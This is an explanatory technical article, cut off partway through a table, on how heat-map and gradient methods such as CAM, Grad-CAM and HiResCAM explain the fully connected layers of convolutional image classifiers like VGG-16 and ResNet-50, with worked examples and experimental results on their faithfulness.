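# Explaining the decisions of fully connected layers in convolutional image classifiers

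## What do the fully connected layers do that kernels and feature maps do not show?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Its convolutional layers slide kernels, which are small grids of learned weights, over their input. Each kernel produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high where the kernel's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. Everything after the last convolutional layer is the head, which turns the feature maps into class scores. The head contains one or more fully connected layers, also called dense layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant called the bias.

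Kernels and feature maps are grids, so they are easy to display as pictures, and people often look at these pictures first to see what a network has learned. But the fully connected layers, or head, produce the class scores, and explaining how those layers work takes other methods. Researchers have developed many: heat maps weighted by class, gradients, rules that divide a score backwards through the layers, experiments that alter the image, and heads simple enough to interpret directly.

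### One image through VGG-16

VGG-16 is a good example because its design is simple and its fully connected head is very large. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network passes a 224×224-pixel colour image through thirteen convolutional layers with 3×3 kernels, each followed by a ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative values to zero. Five max-pooling layers along the way keep only the largest value in each 2×2 window, so the grid shrinks from 224 cells a side to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, while the number of feature maps grows from 64 to 512. The last pooling layer outputs a block of 7×7×512 activations, which is 512 feature maps of 49 cells each.

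Flattening comes next, and it computes nothing. It writes the block out as one row of 25,088 numbers. The first fully connected layer then has 4,096 units, and unit $j$ computes

$$h_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{512}\sum_{u=1}^{7}\sum_{v=1}^{7} w_{j,k,u,v}\,A_k(u,v)\Big),$$

where $A_k(u,v)$ is the activation of map $k$ in row $u$ and column $v$. The weight $w_{j,k,u,v}$ depends on the position as well as on the map. One unit can count a map in favour at the top left, against at the bottom right, and not at all in the middle. A convolution cannot do that, since a kernel applies the same weights everywhere.

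The second layer has another 4,096 units, each a weighted sum of the first 4,096, again with a ReLU. The third has 1,000 units, one for each class, and no ReLU. Its outputs $z_c$ are the logits, the raw class scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

Only differences between logits matter here. A feature that adds 3 to all thousand of them leaves every probability where it was.

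To run the network on larger test images, Simonyan and Zisserman rewrote the first fully connected layer as a convolution with 7×7 kernels and the other two as convolutions with 1×1 kernels. The weights of all three layers can therefore be viewed as kernels and printed as images. But the first layer alone would fill about 2.1 million 7×7 images (4,096 units times 512 maps), and the next two layers mix its outputs further.

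The parameter counts below for VGG-16 are based on a layer table by the University of Waikato. Those for the newer ResNet-50 are based on the total in PyTorch's documentation and the dimensions of the model's last layer.

| Network | Before the head | Fully connected layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14,714,688 | 123,642,856 (89%) | 138,357,544 |
| ResNet-50 | 23,508,032 | 2,049,000 (8%) | 25,557,032 |

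VGG-16's first fully connected layer alone has 102.8 million parameters. In AlexNet, its predecessor from 2012, the two hidden fully connected layers also hold most of the parameters, 54.5 million of 62.4 million according to *Tensor Contraction Layers for Parsimonious Deep Nets* (2017).

ResNet-50 gets by with so few because of global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this as a substitute for the dense layers, on the grounds that they overfit easily. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, kept one dense layer after the pooling. In ResNet-50 it takes 2,048 means $\bar A_k$ and computes

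$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048} w_{c,k}\,\bar A_k .$$

The input to this fully connected head no longer includes spatial position. Its two million parameters still determine the ranking of the classes as fully as the 124 million in VGG-16's head do.

Even this head can lose what the feature maps contain. Because the formula is linear, each logit is the average of the logits the same layer would produce for each grid cell separately. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) uses this fact to examine the predictions cell by cell. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers usually get wrong, ResNet-50 ranked the right class first for 7.2% of the images, while the right class came first in at least one cell for 38.9%. A grid offers many chances to be right, so the second figure overstates the network's ability, but it suggests that evidence for the right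 class was often present and was lost in the averaging.

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) remark in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that a single linear layer has been a dominant choice for the classification head since ResNet. Heads with several layers are now found mostly in applied work, where a group takes a network with ImageNet weights, discards some or all of the head and trains a replacement on its own, much smaller dataset. *Retinal Disease Classification from Fundus Images using CNN Transfer Learning* (2026) puts dense layers of 500, 100 and 2 units on a VGG-16 with frozen convolutional layers. *Multi-Class Brain Tumor Classification Using Advanced Deep Learning Models* (2026) does much the same with a hidden layer of 512 units. *A Comparison of Selected Image Transformation Techniques for Malware Classification* (2025) applies VGG-16, with its three dense layers,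 to malware files converted into images.

A classifier that uses global average pooling can still have several dense layers in its head. *Automated Detection of Malignant Lesions in the Ovary Using Deep Learning Models* (2026) follows the pooling with three hidden dense layers. In *Optimised Deep Learning for Gastrointestinal Polyp Classification*, Gu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) replaced ResNet-50's one dense layer with three. Some new designs include hidden dense layers from the start. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a lightweight classifier of plant diseases, has two, and its head holds 14.3% of the trainable parameters.

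### What pictures of kernels and feature maps can show

The first convolutional layer is the easiest to interpret. In AlexNet, this layer has 96 kernels of 11×11 cells, each with a red, a green and a blue channel, so every kernel can be shown as a small colour image. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, give this as a case where plotting the weights is informative, but warn that it is an exception. In deeper layers, the channels no longer represent colours, and the nonlinear functions between layers can make plots of the weights misleading. In VGG-16, even the first-layer kernels can show very little pattern because they are only 3×3.

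Feature maps are more helpful than kernels because they keep the layout of the image, so one can lay a map beside the photograph and see where the kernel responded. But there are many maps (512 for one photograph in VGG-16's last block), and each shows where a kernel responded but not which feature it responded to. A region contains colour, texture and shape, and *Understanding of Kernels in CNN Models by Suppressing Irrelevant Visual Features* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) points out that any one of these may have caused the activation. The paper's method alters the image to keep the chosen kernel's map unchanged while bringing all the other maps in that layer as close to zero as possible. For one first-layer kernel, the remaining content was green, although the active regions of the original image also contained other colours.

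A project at Delft University of Technology illustrates how much images of kernels and feature maps show in practice. In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) trained a network to list the LEGO bricks visible in a photograph. Their 1,636 photographs each showed 1 to 10 bricks from a box of 85 types. The network was modelled on AlexNet, with five convolutional and three dense layers. After 40 passes through the training data, the first-layer kernels included thin-line detectors, half-formed edge detectors and many patches of nearly uniform colour, which makes sense for bricks that differ in colour. The second-layer kernels were unreadable. In the last convolutional layer, most feature maps responded almost only to bricks, and a minority to the background. Some maps picked out particular bricks, but most responded about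 equally to all of them.

Cian and colleagues read this last observation as a sign that the network could not yet tell the bricks apart, and they were probably right. They report a binary accuracy of 84.71%. If that figure counts each label separately, as the term usually implies, a network that answered "absent" for every brick in every photograph would have scored at least 88%, because each photograph lacks at least 75 of the 85 types. (The training discouraged that answer by penalising a missed brick 22 times as heavily as a false alarm.) So the feature maps gave a useful warning. The researchers still consider pictures of kernels and feature maps little more than a smoke test, because the pictures cover the convolutional layers and leave out the dense ones. For a fuller account they turn to Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps by gradients of the class score, and LIME, which fits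 a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image.

### Two classifiers with the same feature maps

Kernels and feature maps do not determine how a network ranks the classes, however well the network performs. The last layer of any trained classifier can be written as $z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}h_j$, where $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$ and the $h_j$ are the layer's inputs. If we copy the network and flip the sign of every weight and bias in the copy's last layer, its logits become $-z_c$, so it ranks the classes in reverse order. The two networks still have the same kernels and produce the same feature maps for every image.

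Suppose a toy head receives two pooled feature maps, one for fur with a mean of 2.0 and one for wheels with a mean of 0.5. The cat logit is fur minus wheels, which is 1.5, and the truck logit is wheels minus fur, which is −1.5. Softmax turns these logits into a 95% probability of "cat". The copy, given the same inputs, returns a 95% probability of "truck".

An explanation that uses only the kernels and feature maps is identical for both networks. It cannot explain the answer "cat", because it would fit the answer "truck" equally well. Adding the activations of the fully connected hidden layers does not solve this. In VGG-16 the flip leaves both hidden layers unchanged, so all 8,192 of their activations are the same in the two networks, and finding the difference requires looking at the last layer's weights.

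Nobody trains the flipped copy, so a network with a map for fur and a good test score almost certainly counts fur towards cats. But that inference relies on the test score and on common knowledge about cats, and it is least reliable when the network is wrong or is right for a strange reason, which is when people most want an explanation. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues retell the case of a classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. A feature map that responds to snow looks like harmless background unless one knows its weight in the "wolf" score.

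Besides, applied work often comes close to this construction. The retinal classifier above uses the ImageNet network's convolutional layers unchanged, so everything it learned about eyes is in the layers on top. A given photograph of a retina yields the same feature maps whether those layers sort healthy eyes from diseased ones or dogs from fire engines.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a VGG-like network in which the bottom 54 rows of pixels, about 24% of the image, cannot affect any score. They removed the last pooling layer, which left feature maps of 14×14 cells, and fixed at zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of cells to the first dense layer. They trained the other weights on ImageNet as usual, and the right class was among the network's five highest scores 87.0% of the time. The kernels still slide over the bottom strip, and an animal there still produces activations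 that look just like those that do affect the scores.

The argument is limited because feature maps are the head's only input. Two images with the same maps get the same scores, and anything missing from the maps cannot affect the decision. The argument also does not apply to networks without dense layers. *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) tests one such design, in which the mean of each final feature map is the score for one class. This design has no dense-layer weights to flip, and each map already shows the evidence for its class, though how the earlier layers produced the map remains unexplained.

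### Two questions and some terms

An explanation of the head can show which features or image regions counted for or against a class, or which hidden units they acted through. Zhuang and colleagues sort the literature in a similar way, separating methods that interpret only a prediction from methods that also interpret internal units. ResNet-50's own head has no hidden units, since the pooled maps feed the logits directly, but VGG-16's head has them. If the wheels in a photograph raise VGG-16's truck logit by 2 through one hidden unit and lower it by 2 through another, a method that scores image regions will give the wheels zero, which is the correct total but doesn't show the two opposing effects.

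The answer is usually a set of attributions, numbers that measure how much each input, feature or unit contributed to a score. The attributions for an image's pixels form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map or heat map.

A share needs a point of comparison. The baseline is the reference input against which a method measures contributions, for instance a black image or activations of zero. Write $x$ for the actual input, $x'$ for the baseline and $a_i$ for the attributions to class $c$. A method has the property of completeness if

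$$\sum_i a_i = z_c(x) - z_c(x'),$$

so that the attributions add up to the score, or to its difference from the baseline's score. In a linear head the natural choice is the weight times the change in the input. For the toy classifier's cat logit and a baseline of zero, fur gets +2.0 and wheels −0.5, which add up to 1.5. Now let the baseline be an average photograph, with 1.5 for fur and 1.0 for wheels. Fur gets +0.5, and so do the wheels, because there is less of them than usual. The sum is again correct (1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0), but the wheels have changed sides. Neither answer is a mistake. They answer different questions, and an attribution without its baseline is hard to interpret.

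Completeness is easy to check but also easy to satisfy, because an explanation that assigns the entire difference to one arbitrary pixel still has the correct sum. The goal is fidelity, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the model computed. Many papers call this faithfulness, and Cian and colleagues mention one that calls it completeness, so "completeness" can refer to either property. Fidelity also depends on what the explanation is supposed to cover. The LEGO study rates kernel pictures as very faithful because they display every weight. That is true for the convolutional layers, but the pictures don't explain the whole prediction because they omit the fully connected layers.

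A user's preference for an explanation does not measure its fidelity either. In the second half of the LEGO study, ten people each looked at ten photographs with a Grad-CAM and a LIME explanation side by side and chose the one that made them trust the network more. On average, 80% chose Grad-CAM. The participants did not know which method had produced which explanation, and the network's prediction was hidden so that its correctness would not sway them. Hiding the prediction was reasonable in a test of trust, but it also meant that participants could have chosen a heat map with a neat patch over a brick even if that brick had played no part in the score.

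## What do class activation maps show about the fully connected layers?

A class activation map is a heat map of how much each location in an image contributes to the score for one class. Most methods compute these contributions by weighting the feature maps with the fully connected layers' weights or with gradients of the score. How much the map shows about the fully connected layers depends on how many there are and whether pooling comes before them.

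The simplest head is a single fully connected layer that takes the flattened feature maps directly. Its logit for class $c$ is

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k \sum_{u,v} w_{c,k,u,v}\,A_k(u,v).$$

Each term multiplies one activation by one weight, and each activation belongs to a known cell of the grid. So we can collect the terms cell by cell:

$$H_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{c,k,u,v}\,A_k(u,v).$$

Adding up $H_c$ over all the cells uses every term of the double sum exactly once, which means that

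$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{u,v} H_c(u,v).$$

Draelos and Carin (2020) named this map HiResCAM, short for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. They define it by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the score $z_c$ with respect to that activation, then summing over the feature maps. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes, and in a single linear layer it equals the weight.

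HiResCAM is complete here with zero activations as the baseline, because a grid of zeros gets a score of $b_c$. It is also faithful, because its products are the numbers that the layer adds to compute the logit. Draelos and Carin compare the layer to a linear regression on features that the convolutional layers extract.

The heat map still hides some of the contributions of individual feature maps. If the fur map adds 2 at a cell and the wheel map subtracts 2, the heat map shows 0 there. Summing the individual products over the grid instead of over the feature maps gives separate totals for fur and wheels. Software also usually applies a ReLU, which sets negative cells to 0, and rescales the rest to the range from 0 to 1. After that, the values no longer add up to the class score.

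### CAM and global average pooling

In a head like ResNet-50's, the layer receives only the mean of each feature map. Every cell of map $k$ then has the same weight, $w_{c,k}/N$, where $N$ is the number of cells, and the formula becomes

$$H_c(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_{c,k}\,A_k(u,v).$$

Without the constant $1/N$, this is the original method, CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), five years before HiResCAM. They pooled with a sum instead of a mean and set the bias to zero, arguing that it hardly affects accuracy. The cells of their map therefore add up to the logit.

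The head has no spatial information, so the positions in a class activation map (CAM) come from the feature maps. The head determines how much each feature counts for the class, wherever the feature occurs. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlights the round upper part and the map for "palace" highlights the flat part below. Both maps combine the same feature maps with different weights. If we flip the signs of the last layer, as in the previous section, every cell of the CAM also changes sign. CAM therefore distinguishes the original network from the flipped one, while pictures of kernels and feature maps do not.

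To apply CAM to AlexNet and VGG, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the dense layers with a new convolutional layer, global average pooling and a single dense layer, then train the modified networks further on ImageNet. Top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. Because the maps come from the modified networks, they do not explain the three dense layers of the original VGG.

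Even where CAM is exact, it explains a logit, while the probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If we add the same number to the fur map's weight for all thousand classes, no probability changes, but every class's map shows more fur. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) proposes a head with sigmoid outputs to give the weights an absolute meaning. A simpler remedy is to subtract a rival class's map, which cancels the added fur. Finer-CAM also compares classes, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as explaining why a class scores higher than a similar one.

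### Grad-CAM and the averaged weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a map for any convolutional network, without rebuilding or retraining it. Outside CAM's architecture there may be no single weight that connects a feature map to a class, so they used the gradient in its place. The method runs the image through the network, propagates the gradient of the chosen logit back to the last convolutional layer, and averages it over each feature map:

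$$\alpha_{c,k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_k(u,v)}.$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these averages as weights and removes the negative values:

$$L_c(u,v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{c,k}\,A_k(u,v)\Big).$$

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because cells with negative values probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps located objects less well. Reversing the sign of the gradient produces a map of the evidence against a class. This map highlights regions whose removal should make the network more confident in that class, and Selvaraju and colleagues call it a counterfactual explanation.

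With global average pooling and one dense layer, the gradient is $w_{c,k}/N$ in every cell. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore leaves it unchanged, and CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heat map after rescaling. This applies to the standard forms of ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. The averaging also changes nothing when several dense layers follow the pooling, as in the ovary and polyp classifiers of the previous section. These layers receive only the mean of each map, so a small change to a map affects the score equally whichever cell it occurs in.

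Averaging the gradients is no longer harmless when the head takes flattened maps. With a single dense layer, the gradient in each cell is that cell's own weight, and Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for a map with their mean. For example, the layer might have zero bias and take one feature map with four cells, giving each cell in the top row a weight of 1 and each cell in the bottom row a weight of 0.

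| Row | Activations | Weights | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Bottom | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The score is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2, and it comes entirely from the top row. HiResCAM assigns 1 to each of the top cells and 0 to each of the bottom cells. Grad-CAM multiplies all four activations by the mean weight of 0.5, so its brightest cells are in the bottom row, which has no effect on the score. Its values add up to 5 rather than the score of 2.

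The missing −3 has a precise meaning. For any one feature map, with mean weight $\bar w$ and mean activation $\bar A$,

$$\sum_{u,v} w(u,v)A(u,v) = N\bar w\bar A + \sum_{u,v}\big(w(u,v)-\bar w\big)\big(A(u,v)-\bar A\big).$$

Grad-CAM's values add up to the first term on the right, which is 4 × 0.5 × 2.5 = 5 in the example. Grad-CAM omits the second term, which is −3 here. The second term is positive when the map is active where its weights are high and negative when it is active where they are low. It is the part of the score that depends on where a feature occurs, which a dense layer on flattened maps can compute but a pooled head cannot.

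The error can also remove evidence from the map. With weights of −1 on the top row and 1 on the bottom row, the same activations produce a score of 6, but the Grad-CAM map is blank because the weights average to zero.

Draelos and Carin looked for the effect in variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer without global average pooling. They trained both networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. For all 20 classes, Grad-CAM's maps in both networks deviated from the products that the dense layer adds up. HiResCAM's maps had zero deviation, which is true by definition. In a related network trained to detect abnormalities in chest scans, some of Grad-CAM's maps for lung findings highlighted the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM's highlighted the lungs.

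On photographs, though, Grad-CAM's maps often look better. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers both maps for 250 combinations of image and class and collected five answers to each question. For dogs, 71% of the answers said Grad-CAM's highlight was bigger and 14% said HiResCAM's was. For potted plants, 22% said Grad-CAM's and 68% said HiResCAM's. For most classes the workers also found Grad-CAM's highlight smoother and more focused on the named object, and for the ResNet variant it overlapped slightly more with the object's true outline (31.8% against 29.1%, where 100% is a perfect match). Draelos and Carin rightly don't take this as evidence that Grad-CAM is the better explanation. A network may recognise boats by the water around them, and a faithful map would then highlight the water and score badly.

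### Other ways to choose one weight per map

Many later methods keep Grad-CAM's weighted sum but compute the weights differently. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) observed in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM often highlights only part of an object, or only some of several objects of the same class. To show why, they use three 80-cell feature maps that respond to different parts of an object, in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts appear faint in the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which gives all three maps a weight of 1 in this example.

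Grad-CAM++ still gives each feature map one weight for all its cells, so it cannot represent a layer that treats the top and the bottom of a map differently. It also loses information in networks where CAM is exact, because feature maps with a negative weight for the class have no positive gradients there and are left out. In the toy classifier of the previous section, wheels lower the cat logit by 0.5, so Grad-CAM++ would ignore them.

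XGrad-CAM averages the gradients, weighting each by the activation in its cell. For the 2×2 example, the resulting weight is (1×1 + 1×1 + 4×0 + 4×0)/10 = 0.2, which gives a map with 0.2 in each top cell and 0.8 in each bottom cell. These values add up to the correct score of 2, so XGrad-CAM is complete here, but it assigns four fifths of the score to the bottom row, which contributed nothing.

Other methods replace the averaged gradient with something else. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it, and bases the map's weight on the score of the result. This takes one run of the network per map. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) mentions a faster method, Group-CAM, which does this for groups of similar maps. Ablation-CAM sets one feature map at a time to zero and bases its weight on the relative drop in the score. Opti-CAM searches for the weights that produce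 the highest class score when the combined map is used to mask the image. EigenCAM takes the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and uses no class score, so the network with flipped signs would get an identical heat map.

LayerCAM is closer to HiResCAM, because it multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell. But it keeps only the positive gradients, so, like Grad-CAM++, it omits features that count against the class.

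### Several fully connected layers

Grad-CAM was meant for networks like VGG-16, whose head has three dense layers with ReLUs between them. HiResCAM works there too, in the sense that one can compute it, but its guarantee no longer holds. With a single hidden layer the logit is already

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j + \sum_k\sum_{u,v} w_{j,k,u,v}\,A_k(u,v)\Big).$$

For a given image, some hidden units are active and the others output zero. The gradient with respect to $A_k(u,v)$ is the sum of $w_{c,j}\,w_{j,k,u,v}$ over the active units only. These sums act as weights for this image and for small changes to it. A larger change in one cell can switch units on or off, which changes the weights for every cell, including that one.

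The logit now equals the sum of HiResCAM's values, plus $b_c$ and the bias of each active hidden unit multiplied by that unit's output weight. The total contribution of the biases varies from image to image and can't be assigned to any location.

A made-up head with one cell is enough to show how bad the result can be. Call the cell's activation $a$, and let the score be

$$z = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-2).$$

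At $a = 3$ the first unit is off and the second outputs 1, so the score is 1. The gradient is also 1, and HiResCAM gives the cell 1 × 3 = +3. If the cell were empty, the score would be 4. Compared with the zero baseline, the activation lowered the score by 3, and HiResCAM reports that it raised the score by 3. (The remainder is −2, so the sum is still correct.)

Trained heads probably don't behave this way in most cells, but the method doesn't rule it out. Draelos and Carin state that neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM carries a guarantee for heads with several dense layers. For sensitive applications, they recommend a network that ends in a single dense layer.

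Part of the guarantee still holds. If every weight from a cell into the first dense layer is zero, the gradient at that cell is zero no matter how many layers follow, so HiResCAM is zero there too. The averaging in Grad-CAM can give such a cell a positive value, as it did in the bottom row of the 2×2 example.

### Heat in a part of the image that cannot matter

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this on the masked VGG of the previous section, in which zero weights keep the bottom strip of the image from affecting any score. The mask reduced accuracy less than one might expect, probably because the main object tends to be near the centre of the photograph. The network's top-ranked class was right for 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images with the mask, compared with 71.5% for the same network without it.

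They also proved a theorem about a much smaller, untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one dense layer. All its weights are random except the dense layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps, which are zero. If there are more than 20 kernels, Grad-CAM's value, averaged over the random draws, is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the lower half. The theorem's lower bound on this average grows with the brightness of the image patch and is the same whether or not the dense layer is connected to that patch.

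This effect depends largely on the final ReLU, because random weights are negative as often as positive and without the ReLU the values would average out to zero everywhere. Since the theorem assumes random weights, it describes Grad-CAM's behavior on an untrained network, and the experiment was needed to find out whether training removes the problem.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images, one image for each of 100 animal classes. Every image has one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the bottom strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they used the image generator DALL·E 3 to draw one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the pictures to fit. They then computed a heat map for the class the network predicted and compared the intensity in the strip with the intensity of the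 whole map.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

Intensity here means the square root of the sum of squared values, so the percentages are not the strip's share of the total heat. A uniform heat map would score 49%, because the strip covers 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM scored below this, so it did concentrate on the upper part of the image, while EigenCAM scored slightly above it. The correct value is zero, and every method with one weight per feature map scored higher than that.

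HiResCAM's zero is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because it follows directly from the zero weights. The masked network has three dense layers, so HiResCAM has no general guarantee here, and the experiment does not test whether it divides the score correctly among the cells that do count. The experiment also does not measure how wrong Grad-CAM is on an ordinary VGG-16, where the weights differ from place to place but do not vanish over a whole region. Still, a user who saw a highlighted animal in the strip would wrongly conclude that it had contributed to the prediction.

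### From grid cells to pixels

HiResCAM has a defect of its own in this experiment. Its heat maps are blank over 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image cannot affect the scores. The defect comes from stretching a 14×14 grid over 224×224 pixels, not from the products. This stretching treats each cell as if it described the 16×16 pixels beneath it.

After thirteen convolutions and four poolings, a cell in VGG-16's last convolutional layer can respond to a much larger area, up to 196 pixels a side. The masked network's dense layers use only the top five rows of cells. These lie over the top 80 rows of pixels but respond to pixels as far down as row 170. HiResCAM assigns their contributions to the top of the image, and interpolation between cells extends the highlight to row 88. Rows 89 to 170, about 37% of the image, always appear blank even though they can change the prediction.

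Every class activation map from a late layer has this limitation, including CAM in the networks where it is exact. The map divides the score correctly among the cells of the grid, and the step from cells to pixels is an approximation. In ResNet-50 the grid has only 7×7 cells, each laid over 32×32 pixels. Zhou and colleagues removed some of GoogLeNet's later layers to get a 14×14 grid instead of 7×7. The modified network failed to classify and locate the object in 43.0% of images, against 49.3% for the original, even though it was the worse classifier of the two. (An image counted as a success if any of five guesses was right.)

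Selvaraju and colleagues point out that a coarse highlight on a cat does not explain why the network chose "tiger cat". They multiplied Grad-CAM's map by a pixel-level gradient picture to bring out details such as the stripes. Computing the map at an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but they found that Grad-CAM's maps became steadily worse at earlier layers, because early features are small and less related to any particular class.

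### Newer methods

Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on class activation methods published since 2016. They list low spatial resolution and uncertain faithfulness among the recurring gaps in methods that explain convolutional networks. Recent proposals address resolution more than faithfulness.

In 2025, researchers who wanted to avoid averaged weights mostly used older methods that do without them. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on wildlife monitoring, uses HiResCAM and LayerCAM instead of Grad-CAM to explain a detector of animals in aerial photographs, because the animals are often small and averaging over the whole map blurs them. Fusion-CAM combines a gradient-based map with one made by masking the image. The methods it describes for making both kinds of map, such as XGrad-CAM and Score-CAM, use one weight per feature map, and merging the resulting maps does not recover the weights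 that the head applies at each position.

*Region-CAM* (2025) combines information from several layers and uses shallow features to find the boundaries of regions. It aims to cover whole objects so that the maps can serve as training data for other models. That goal is useful, but Draelos and Carin's objection applies. If the network relied on the dog's head, a map that covers the entire dog outlines the animal better but explains the network's decision less accurately.

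*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduced RefineCAM to address the coarse grid. RefineCAM computes a class activation map at several layers, enlarges the maps to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map, so the deep layers suppress noise from the shallow layers, which supply the detail.

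Domeniconi and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images using their own composite quality score, where higher is better. For ResNet-18, it raised the score of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51. For VGG-11, the only one of their four networks with several dense layers, the score rose from 0.22 to 0.27, with a spread between images of more than 0.3. Both tests started from a map of the shallowest layer, where these methods are noisiest, so the gain over the usual map from the last layer may be smaller.

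Multiplication can only darken a map, and Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM cannot restore a region that the original maps omit. On the masked VGG, if RefineCAM started from HiResCAM maps, rows 89 to 170 would stay blank because the map from the last layer is zero there. If it started from Grad-CAM maps, the false highlights in the bottom strip would disappear only where the map from at least one of the layers was already dark.

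## How do gradients trace a score through several fully connected layers?

In a head with hidden layers, as the previous section showed, the weight between a feature and a class depends on which units the image activates. Once we know those units, what remains of the head is a linear function, and a small network is enough to see this. It takes two features with activations $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 1$ (from here on, $a_i$ stands for an activation) and has two hidden units and one score:

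$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2) = 1,\qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1) = 2,\qquad z = 3h_1 - h_2 = 1.$$

Both hidden units are active, so both ReLUs pass their input on unchanged and we can leave them out:

$$z = 3(a_1 - a_2) - (a_1 + a_2 - 1) = 2a_1 - 4a_2 + 1.$$

For this image, the first feature has an effective weight of 2, the second has −4, and the bias term is 1.

### One linear function for each image

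The same substitution works in a head of any depth. Inactive units drop out, together with all their weights. For layer $l$, let $W_l$ be the weights, $b_l$ the biases and $D_l$ a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. VGG-16's head, with its three layers, then becomes

$$z = W_3D_2W_2D_1W_1\,a + \big(b_3 + W_3D_2b_2 + W_3D_2W_2D_1b_1\big).$$

The long product in front of $a$ is the effective weight matrix, a term from *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025). It has one row per class, and each row holds 25,088 weights, one for every activation that enters the head. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues derived the weights and the bias term in closed form for ReLU networks of any depth in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020). The formula is exact for the image in question.

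Row $c$ of the matrix product is the gradient of $z_c$ with respect to the activations, so one backward pass through the head computes it without computing the full product.

The formula holds as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. In the small network, this requires $a_1 > a_2$ and $a_1 + a_2 > 1$. Each hidden unit adds one such inequality, and *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) describes the region around an input as the intersection of the resulting half-spaces. VGG-16's head has 8,192 hidden units. Sudjianto and colleagues built a toy network with two inputs and six hidden units, which divided a square of possible inputs into 22 regions, each with its own linear function. They found that regions containing a single training example were a serious problem in over-parametrised networks. The formula for such a region is accurate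 for that example but may be of little use for explaining others.

### The score as a sum over paths

The effective weight of $a_1$ is the sum of +3 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$. We can see these parts by following each path separately. A path starts at a feature or a bias, goes through one unit in every remaining hidden layer and ends at the score. If all its units are active, the path contributes its starting value times the product of its weights.

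| Path | Product of weights | Starting value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 \to h_1 \to z$ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | +6 |
| $a_2 \to h_1 \to z$ | −1 × 3 = −3 | 1 | −3 |
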